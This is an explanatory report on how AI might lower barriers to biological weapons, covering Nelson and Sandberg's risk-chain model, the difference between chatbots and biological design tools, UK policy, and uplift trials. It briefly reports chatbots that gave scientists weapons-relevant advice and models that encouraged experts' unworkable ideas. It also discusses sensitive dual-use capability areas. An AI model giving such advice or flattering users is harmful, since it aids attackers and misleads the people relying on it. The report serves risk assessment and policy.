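# Cassidy Nelson on how AI could lower barriers to biological weapons

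## Who Cassidy Nelson is, and what it means to lower a barrier

Cassidy Nelson is a medical doctor and biosecurity researcher who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in London. Biosecurity means protecting people, animals and crops from dangerous organisms, whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. Since 2023, Nelson has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could make biological weapons easier to develop. A biological weapon combines a harmful organism or toxin with a means of spreading it to a target.

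Nelson came to the subject through medicine. According to *Cassidy Nelson*, her profile page at the University of Oxford's Mathematical Ecology Research Group (MERG), she studied neuroscience, developmental biology and medicine at the University of Queensland and took a Master of Public Health at the University of Melbourne. She then spent more than five years in hospital and laboratory medicine, disease control and biosecurity. In October 2018 she joined MERG as a doctoral student, modelling how much diagnostic tests help control an outbreak of an unfamiliar pathogen. She also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied risks to humanity as a whole. She was interested in deliberate outbreaks before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues sent a UK parliamentary committee written evidence on emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons. A year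 later, Nelson and Lewis (2020) warned in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security* that preparing only for natural pandemics would leave the country open to accidents and attacks.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) advises the British government on extreme risks, which it defines as high-impact threats with global reach. By 2024 Nelson was its Head of Biosecurity Policy, according to its *Our Team* page. CLTR starts from the view that misuse of biotechnology or powerful AI would probably be more destructive than Covid-19. Its *About* page states this view and includes pandemics engineered with AI among its examples of extreme risks.

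Her wording on AI has hardened. In 2023 she and a CLTR colleague, Sophie Rose, published the report *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*. In their announcement, *Report launch*, they wrote of new capabilities that "may lower barriers to the misuse of biological agents". In February 2026, Hersman and Nelson wrote in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an article for TIME magazine, that the barriers to engineering a pandemic "have been lowered". The second claim needs much more evidence than the first, and a clear idea of what a barrier is.

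### What stands in the way

A barrier is anything that stops a person who wants a biological weapon from getting one, such as a lack of knowledge, skill, materials or equipment. Governments also put up barriers on purpose. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) gives export controls and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA as examples. Lowering a barrier improves a given person's chance of getting past it, even if the barrier remains.

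Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) treats that comparison as the key question about chatbots. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to a user who would have found the textbook anyway, but it gives some to a user who would have given up looking or misread the textbook.

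Nelson's argument involves two kinds of AI. Large language models (LLMs) are general-purpose systems that learn mainly from text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AI-enabled biological tools, or biological tools for short, are specialised systems that learn from biological data, for example to predict the structure of a protein. Those that propose new proteins, genomes or other designs are called biological design tools. Most biological tools take expertise to run, which is itself a barrier. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, tested whether LLM agents, meaning LLMs that can operate software, could run them for a non-expert. The agents managed many of the first steps, though not reliably. LLMs may therefore lower the barrier to using biological tools.

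Writers on the subject also distinguish between a floor, which is the skill a person needs to cause harm at all, and a ceiling, which is the worst harm the most capable actor could cause. These correspond to the two quantities in Walsh's definition of risk, the probability of a scenario and its consequence. Lowering the floor gives more people a chance of succeeding, while raising the ceiling makes the worst outcome worse, even if no one else becomes able to cause harm. "Lowering barriers" usually refers to the floor, but helping an expert past a barrier may also raise the ceiling.

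The most disputed barrier is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The usual example is working out why an experiment failed. In this report, a novice is a person with little or no laboratory training in biology. Novices have hardly any tacit knowledge and may not be able to gain it from reading alone.

The rarity of biological attacks gives some idea of how much these barriers have mattered. The Global Terrorism Database lists 209,706 attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, involved a biological weapon, according to the Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats*. The count doesn't distinguish people who tried and failed to get such a weapon from people who never wanted one. The second group is surely larger, since most terrorists have had simpler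 means available. Most states have renounced these weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty in force since 1975 that bans their development and stockpiling.

Still, lack of intent does not explain everything, because some groups had the intent, money and staff but achieved little. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attempted biological attacks in 1993 and failed. Several state programmes spent heavily over many years for modest military results. Part of the trouble was organisational, because a weapons programme has to hand work from one team to the next and relies on the know-how of particular people, who may leave or fall out. Secrecy makes this worse, since managers who cannot ask outsiders to check a result have to trust the subordinate who reports it.

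Whether AI changes any of this depends partly on how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is, and specialists disagree about that. Peppin and colleagues call the remaining barriers formidable and cite estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. The US National Academies found, in a report quoted by the University of Cambridge, that biological tools do not necessarily make it easier to get from a digital design to physical work. By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and so create a false sense of security. The history of failed programmes cannot settle the disagreement, because none of them had an AI system to consult.

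### The risk chain

In 2020, before any of the AI systems now in dispute existed, Nelson and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, published a mathematical model of the problem in *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* Their model, a risk chain, divides the path from intention to harm into stages and assumes that an actor has to pass all of them.

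As Peppin and colleagues summarise it, the chain starts with an actor's intention, which may be malicious, irresponsible or misguided. The intention leads to a biological idea, the idea to biological data, and the data to living material. The actor then has to grow, test and release that material. Only the early stages are a matter of information, so the actor would still have to do the later ones by hand, even with an LLM that explained everything perfectly.

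Sandberg and Nelson treat the stages as independent, so the probabilities multiply. If an actor passes the first stage with probability *p*₁, the second with *p*₂ and so on through *N* stages, the chance of getting all the way is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

and the expected number of successes is *P* times the number of people who try.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the intent and each has a 10% chance of passing each of four stages. The chance of passing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, so the expected number of successes is one. If AI raises the chance at only one stage to 50%, the expected number rises to five. If AI instead doubles the chance at every stage to 20%, it rises to 16. A modest gain at every stage can therefore increase the expected number more than a large gain at one. If the chance at any stage is zero, the expected number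 is zero, whatever AI does for the other three.

Stages are rarely equally difficult, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest one does most to hold actors back. If three stages in the invented example had a 90% chance of success and the fourth had 1%, about 73 of the 10,000 would succeed. Making the three easy stages certain would raise that number only to 100, whereas doubling the chance at the hard stage to 2% would raise it to about 146. An impressive demonstration that AI helps with an easy stage may therefore be very weak evidence that it would help many more actors succeed.

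Their answer to the question in the title depends on the number of stages. The model assigns each actor a level of power and assumes these levels follow a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. The chance of passing a stage follows an S-shaped curve, which is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones. Given these assumptions, if a biological event happens, the likely perpetrator is a strong actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer stages, the likely perpetrator can quickly become a weak actor instead.

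A cruder version, again with invented numbers, shows why. It has 10,000 weak actors, who each have a 10% chance of passing each stage, and ten strong actors, who each have a 90% chance.

| Stages to pass | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

In the 2020 model, each stage removed multiplies a weak actor's chance of success by ten but hardly helps a strong actor, who would have passed it anyway. This part of the model bears most directly on AI, because a system that did a whole stage for its user could change who the likely attacker is as well as how often attacks succeed. Walsh judged in 2024 that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a stage, but he was judging much weaker systems than today's. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) replied to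 Sandberg and Nelson that one stage is so much harder than all the others that only well-resourced actors could produce a weapon of very high consequence.

The independence assumption is questionable. If, in the first example, the same 1,000 people would pass every stage and the other 9,000 would pass none, the pass rate at each stage across the whole group would still be 10%, but 1,000 people would succeed instead of one. Sandberg and Nelson partly address this by tying success to an actor's power, so that a strong actor is strong at every stage. Multiplying average pass rates without such a correction can give a badly wrong answer. Walsh adds that real plots may skip stages and that any single chain oversimplifies some plots, but defends the method because it forces analysts to state their assumptions.

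Walsh also tried the multiplication on real data, from an experiment in which OpenAI had people write answers to planning tasks with or without a chatbot. Using experts' accuracy scores as stand-ins for the probabilities at five stages, Walsh got an average overall chance of success of 0.5% for people with only the internet and 1.7% for people who also had the chatbot. The second figure is more than three times the first, although OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference in the experiment. Multiplying across stages compounds chance differences between the two groups as well as real gains, and writing an accurate answer is much easier than completing a stage, so the figures are best read as a demonstration of the method.

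*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, still uses this approach. Its six-parameter model starts with the number of actors who have both resources and intent, and also covers the chance of an epidemic after an attack.

### Applying it to AI

Nelson and Rose applied this way of thinking to AI in their 2023 report. They went through the development of a biological weapon step by step, "from malicious intention to a deliberate release event", and asked how AI-enabled tools, especially those with specialised life-science capabilities, affected each step. Their stated aim was to make a more specific case for where and how such tools might contribute to misuse. When a concern is about a particular step, officials can look for a way to intervene there and compare one safeguard with another, which they can't do with a general statement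 that AI is dangerous.

They also sorted biological tools into categories, asking what each kind can do, how mature the capability is and which uses carry a high risk of misuse. They wanted to identify the capabilities that most need monitoring and to allow targeted rules "without stifling innovation".

Nelson and Rose warned that without a calibrated understanding, people could overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. Their warning was general, but multiplying the probabilities along the chain suggests how each mistake arises. Someone who sees an LLM answer hard biology questions and concludes that anyone can now build a weapon has mistaken a gain at one stage for a gain at every stage. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the threat because one barrier, such as laboratory skill, remains. Even if that barrier stops nine people in ten, one still gets through, and small gains at the other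 stages multiply to raise the overall chance of success.

Exaggerating the threat could lead to rules that hold back some of the benefits of these same technologies, which Nelson and Rose expected to bring immense progress in areas such as personalised medicine and sustainable agriculture. Failing to recognise a threat leaves people without safeguards against it.

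## Language models and biological tools as two different risks

The right safeguards depend on the kind of AI system. A chatbot and a protein-design program could both contribute to a biological weapon, but they would probably help different people with different parts of the work. Jonas Sandbrink, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the best-known statement of this distinction and introduced the term "biological design tool". In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink argued that LLMs mainly make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools mainly extend what sophisticated actors can do.

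### How the distinction works

The argument about LLMs starts from the premise that some would-be attackers failed because they did not know enough. An LLM can combine information from many sources, explain it in terms a beginner understands, and mention things the beginner would not have thought to ask about. It can also help plan work and troubleshoot failed experiments. An experienced virologist can already do most of this, so beginners gain the most from LLMs.

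The doubtful assumption is that explanation can replace experience. Sandbrink addressed it by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. Some is physical, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, and an LLM can do little about that. Some is tacit only because nobody has written it down, such as a small adjustment to a published method, and some emerges when specialists from several fields pool what they know. Sandbrink thought an LLM could supply the last two kinds. He also warned that people who believe an AI assistant makes a project feasible may be more likely to try it, even if the LLM is not much use. In the risk chain, more attempts raise the expected number of successes even when nobody's individual chances improve.

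An LLM answers in ordinary language, whereas a biological tool may return a protein sequence, a predicted structure or a score, which means little to someone who cannot judge it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a reporter with a PhD in neuroscience described looking up a half-remembered protein in the online database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and glazing over at the results. The same output is very valuable to a specialist, because before 2020 working out the structure of a single protein could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

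Biological tools therefore give the most help to people who are already skilled. Sandbrink concluded that, because design tools can propose things that do not exist in nature, they might eventually allow someone to make pathogens worse than any natural one. The tools might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to states that have found little military use for them.

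If both kinds of AI improve, more people could reach the higher ceiling, and Sandbrink singled out this interaction as crucial to follow. He acknowledged that there was little evidence, calling the risks "still largely speculative". He also allowed for an exception to his scheme, in which a design tool could lower the floor as well if its designs worked at the first attempt, because the user could then skip much of the laboratory testing.

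"Biological tools" is a broad label, and most of the tools it covers have little to do with weapons. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead judged that most of them present limited risks. Nelson and Rose sort the tools by maturity and potential for misuse as well as capability, which helps because a tool with an alarming purpose may work badly, and one that works very well may do a task of no interest to an attacker. The claim that biological tools raise the ceiling applies only to those that are both capable and relevant to weapons.

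### Why CLTR wants separate governance

In 2024 Nelson and three CLTR colleagues, James Smith, Sophie Rose and Richard Moulange, used this distinction in their advice to ministers, *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*. They wrote that efforts to deal with biological misuse of the most advanced general-purpose models had begun, but that narrow, specialist tools would probably need different measures. They did not think that model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, were currently a practical way to assess the risk from biological tools.

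Halstead, a researcher at GovAI who thanked Nelson and others for comments on a draft, explained the difficulty in more detail. Someone testing a chatbot mostly wants to know whether it will give a beginner dangerous information that experts already have, while someone testing a design tool may have to get it to produce dangerous information that nobody had before. Only a laboratory experiment could then show whether the design worked, and the experiment might mean making the thing the tester was worried about. A review of published research is much cheaper and safer, and Halstead credited CLTR researchers with making the same point, but a review can find only what developers have chosen to publish.

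Other policies designed for chatbots also work poorly for biological tools. A handful of companies make the leading LLMs, so a government can negotiate with them, but many research groups across many countries build biological tools, often cheaply. The computing power used to train an LLM is a good guide to its abilities, so governments can aim rules at the largest models. Halstead thought computing power was a less reliable guide for biological tools because they differ so much from one another. Biologists also have a strong tradition of openness. The developers of most leading tools let anyone download and modify them, and they cannot recall a tool once it has spread.

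Smith and colleagues made three recommendations:

- The AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute, should assess the risks through regular reviews of the scientific literature and consultation with experts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) should lead the work.
- The institute and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, should pay for research into technical safeguards. A tool might refuse certain requests, for example, or reserve some capabilities for approved users.
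- DSIT should write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily, while looking into other ways to encourage compliance.

They stopped short of proposing regulation because they did not want to hold back the many beneficial uses of these tools, and because neither the risks nor the possible remedies were understood well enough to define what a law should cover. Reviews and research would supply that understanding and build institutions that a later law might need.

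The recommendation on safeguards is the hardest to reconcile with how biologists work. As Halstead pointed out, users can usually remove safeguards from an open-source model cheaply and easily. Research into better safeguards will therefore achieve little unless developers also keep some control over who can use the riskiest tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has since proposed a managed access framework that combines risk levels for tools, tiers of access and checks that users are legitimate. In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, which include protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Both proposals would reduce the openness that has helped the field advance.

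### What the government has done since

According to the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), the UK government has a permanent team or system for testing whether advanced AI might help people misuse chemistry or biology, and for working with companies on their own risk thresholds. The aim is close to that of the first recommendation, but Smith and colleagues had asked more specifically for a recurring review of biological tools.

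The same report announced voluntary guidance on screening for companies that make synthetic DNA and for their customers. Screening protects against misuse of both LLMs and biological tools because it applies when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. Sandbrink and Halstead had both wanted screening to be mandatory. The government kept open the option of making the guidance statutory.

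A year later the UK government was franker about the problem. In *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), an implementation report published in July, it acknowledged that technology was moving faster than traditional policy could adapt, creating gaps in oversight and regulation. The report also listed new guidance for organisations that hold genomic data.

The largest commitment came in October 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is largely computing and model credits, along with access to their models and technical support. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This work would help against an outbreak whatever its cause, but it places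 no duty on the developers of biological tools.

There seem to be no binding rules for these tools. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, looked at four British policy documents relevant to protein engineering and found no enforceable requirement that applied to an AI-generated design before someone made it. They did the work at a hackathon, without independent legal review, so they could have missed something.

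### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe and CLTR carried out something close to the review that Smith and colleagues had wanted DSIT to lead. Their Global Risk Index, published in 2025, aimed to rank biological tools by how urgently they need attention. Zakaria (2026), one of the RAND Europe researchers, described the method in a presentation, *Global Risk Index*. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation. It found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57. For each of these, it identified where on the risk chain the tool might matter, assessed its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into a single rating. The criteria closely resemble those of Nelson and Rose.

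The team rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several Red tools can predict mutations that may help a pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine designers also want to know about such mutations, so a Red rating alone is not a case for a ban.

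More than 60% of the 13 Red tools, or at least eight, are open source. Transformer reported that RAND and CLTR also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was open source. Developers therefore do not seem to be holding back the riskier tools.

Zakaria presented the Index as a way of choosing tools for deeper assessment, and it works best as a list of what to test first. A Red rating does not mean that anyone has used the tool to make something dangerous, or even tested whether it would give an attacker uplift over older methods. The share of Red tools among the finalists, 23%, cannot be applied to all 1,131 tools, because the team was looking for the state of the art when it picked the finalists. Manlangit and colleagues noted that the Index does not name the tools it rated. They took this to be a deliberate precaution, and a sensible one, but it means outsiders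 cannot check whether a particular rating is fair.

The ratings also go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and their developers were in 24 countries. RAND is therefore building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, to track new tools. A specialised language model will help read technical descriptions and pick out tools for experts to review. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools and points them to voluntary safeguards, though it will not certify a tool as safe.

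### When an agent runs the tool

The distinction between LLMs and biological tools depends on the assumption that only trained people can use the biological tools. Halstead accepted this assumption for the time being, since novices lacked the biology and programming skills, but he and Sandbrink expected general-purpose AI to weaken it. Moulange told Transformer in early 2026 that he expected people to send biological questions to AI agents within the next few years. The agents would use a set of specialised tools and explain the results in plain language.

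In the RAND study of this question, Lee and colleagues first asked agents based on seven LLMs to choose suitable tools. Many of the LLMs scored at or near 80% when a question named a function, such as designing a protein, but all seven did worse when it described a realistic research scenario and left the agent to work out what was needed.

The researchers then had agents use two biological tools for simple tasks. The agents had to navigate each tool's code, identify the information it needed and run it. Most could not do this consistently, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Developers are trying to fix these faults in all kinds of agents, for reasons unrelated to biology, so this part of the barrier may not last.

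Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail they put in their instructions, to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks but not reliably across all of them, so greater knowledge did not always give an advantage, at least for these simple operations. However, the experiment involved no novices, and the agents did not have to design anything dangerous. It is evidence that agents can take over some of the work of running a tool, but not that a novice with an agent could design a weapon.

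An agent can also add to the risk without being a brilliant biologist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, said in a 2026 brief that AI can lower barriers simply by reducing the expertise people need to use existing capabilities.

Floor and ceiling are therefore better treated as two effects than as two kinds of software, because an agent equipped with a biological tool might have both. Zakaria likewise warned that the boundaries between the categories were blurring and that fixed categories miss risks that arise when capabilities combine. There are still reasons to govern biological tools separately, since they are cheap to build, widely dispersed and mostly open, whether a person or an AI agent operates them. But a government that tested LLMs in one programme and reviewed biological tools in another could overlook what they can do together.

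The connection also offers some protection, because an AI company can limit what its own agents do with biological tools that it did not make and does not control. In the RAND study, closed-weight LLMs, whose developers do not release the underlying model, often refused risky requests or a filter blocked them, particularly when a task involved viral proteins.

### From a design to a working virus

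A design tool produces only information, even when an AI agent runs it. Someone still has to turn the design into living material and test whether it works. Biological tools do not necessarily make this step easier, according to the 2025 National Academies report quoted by the University of Cambridge. If they don't, better designs alone would leave most people no closer to a weapon.

Researchers have since shown how much a design tool can contribute once a capable laboratory is involved. They used generative AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Zakaria reported that they then synthesised the genomes and obtained viruses that infected and killed bacteria.

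This result is mainly evidence about the ceiling. The researchers still had to make and test the viruses, the work the National Academies had identified as the bottleneck, and they could test their designs safely on bacteria. Designs for viruses that infect people would be harder to check, and success with bacteriophages does not establish that the same methods would work for them. A tool would lower the floor only if it met the condition Sandbrink set in 2023, that its designs be reliable enough for a user to skip most of the testing. NTI's spring 2026 survey found steady, incremental progress in biological tools, including those for protein design.

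## What tests of AI assistance have found

The most direct way to find out whether AI lowers barriers would be to have some people try to make a biological weapon with AI and others try without it. Nobody can run that experiment. Apart from the danger, making parts of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). Researchers rely on four substitutes instead:

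- They test models alone, usually on hard biology questions. The scores show what a model can answer, but not whether a beginner could get the same answers out of it and act on them.
- They ask people to answer questions or write plans, some with an LLM and some with only the internet. This measures uplift, though only on paper.
- They have people do laboratory work with and without an LLM. Such trials come closest to the real question, but they are slow and rare, and for safety they use harmless materials.
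- They ask experts to read chatbot conversations. An expert may notice a dangerous answer that no standard test would have looked for, but cannot tell from a transcript what the user would have managed without AI.

### Models on their own

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built the Virology Capabilities Test around troubleshooting, the usual example of tacit knowledge. Its 322 questions deal with practical problems in virology experiments. About three dozen leading virologists took parts of it in 2025 and averaged 22%. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

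Less capable models also do fairly well on the test. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model roughly matched the human experts on the text-only questions. Other open-source models did at least as well, so companies can no longer control access to knowledge at this level.

Models do much worse when nobody has framed the problem for them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know what hint to give.

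### People answering questions

RAND published the best-known early comparison in 2024. It assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using an LLM, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). The LLMs dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have since run a similar test on a larger scale. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Those in the biology group had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones an unreleased model had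 helped with. The researchers found no material uplift in biology, which showed the least uplift of the four fields. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale. It had to do so both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise one, so a small but real benefit might not have counted.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They recruited 57 novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having access to LLMs and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one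 longer task each, either with LLMs or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

The novices' accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The reported figure of 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) makes the gain sound slightly larger because it seems to be a ratio of odds, as the interval is. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28% with LLMs and 5% without. The experts scored 22%, but they had no LLM and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

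LLMs helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. In the eighth, a long virology exercise, both groups received the published paper that explained the central method. Novices with only the internet scored 58% and those with LLMs scored 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving both groups the paper removed the LLMs' advantage. If so, much of the LLMs' benefit on the other tasks may have come from helping novices find the right information. This is weak evidence, because some models refused parts of the exercise and the participants' instructions accidentally omitted a required section.

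LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were leaving much of the models' ability unused. On a molecular biology test, for example, the LLMs scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%.

### People working in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far comes from Active Site, a research non-profit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

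For eight weeks the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that together imitate making a virus. Nobody taught them anything except safety and, before the groups were split, four hours on using LLMs. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The table combines those results with the success rates for each task from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

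| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only four people with LLMs and five without completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19% in the two groups. At the much lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that LLMs had no effect, but fairly good evidence against a very large effect.

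Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that an LLM multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with LLMs also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and learned to grow cells about six days sooner.

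The results also provide a check on the 2020 risk chain's assumption that steps are independent. If the three core tasks were independent, about 2% of people with LLMs and just over 1% of those without would be expected to complete all three. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to make the virus. The same able or persistent people probably also did well on all the tasks, so a few capable novices may matter more than the average novice.

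### Why both studies can be right

LLMs more than tripled novices' accuracy in one study but made no clear difference in the laboratory study. Chance alone does not explain the gap, because a gain of three and a half times is outside the plausible range from the laboratory study.

The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues made a large relative gain with LLMs but still gave the wrong answer more than four times in five. Test-takers get credit for each correct answer, but one wrong answer may set back someone making a virus by weeks. The written questions also set out the problem for the novices. In the laboratory, participants had to notice that something was wrong, work out what to ask, and carry out the advice by hand. Both groups there rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

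In the DNA task, where LLM users did worse, bad advice seems to have mattered at least as much as poor lab technique. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' notebooks and chats. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 LLM users who asked for materials appeared to have chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that many had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded.

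On that count, the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Still, it suggests that some of the failures were due to the models' mistakes rather than the novices' lack of skill, and developers can fix a model's mistakes faster than a novice can gain years of experience.

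### Trained biologists and the companies' judgements

People with training are better able to catch such mistakes, and Nelson is particularly concerned about those with some expertise. There is less published evidence about this group, and it comes largely from AI companies.

Anthropic has run trials in which biologists with doctorates write protocols for difficult virology work. Those who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols than colleagues who had only the internet, but every protocol contained a critical error. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's tests, people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives.

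*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in November 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams of experts using the model had 16 hours to produce a report on one of two scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Most participants thought they could not have finished without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Estimates by graders and participants are also weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group.

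Anthropic uses such results to assess its models against two thresholds. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new ones. In September 2026 the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had already called this decision much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

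The CB-1 judgement goes further than the laboratory trial, but the two are compatible because Anthropic was judging newer models, and a company deciding on safeguards has reason to act before anyone has demonstrated uplift. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

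The decision on CB-2 depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the threshold for novel weapons changed in August, so decisions made before and after that date may not be strictly comparable. In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR pointed to the company's dependence on labour-intensive human tests. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but doubted that Anthropic's method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

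### Transcripts and safeguards

Chatbot transcripts have raised more public concern than trials have. In April 2026, The New York Times published *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. Scientists had shared with the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed making and using biological weapons. Some of these scientists had tested models for AI companies. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some of the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans.

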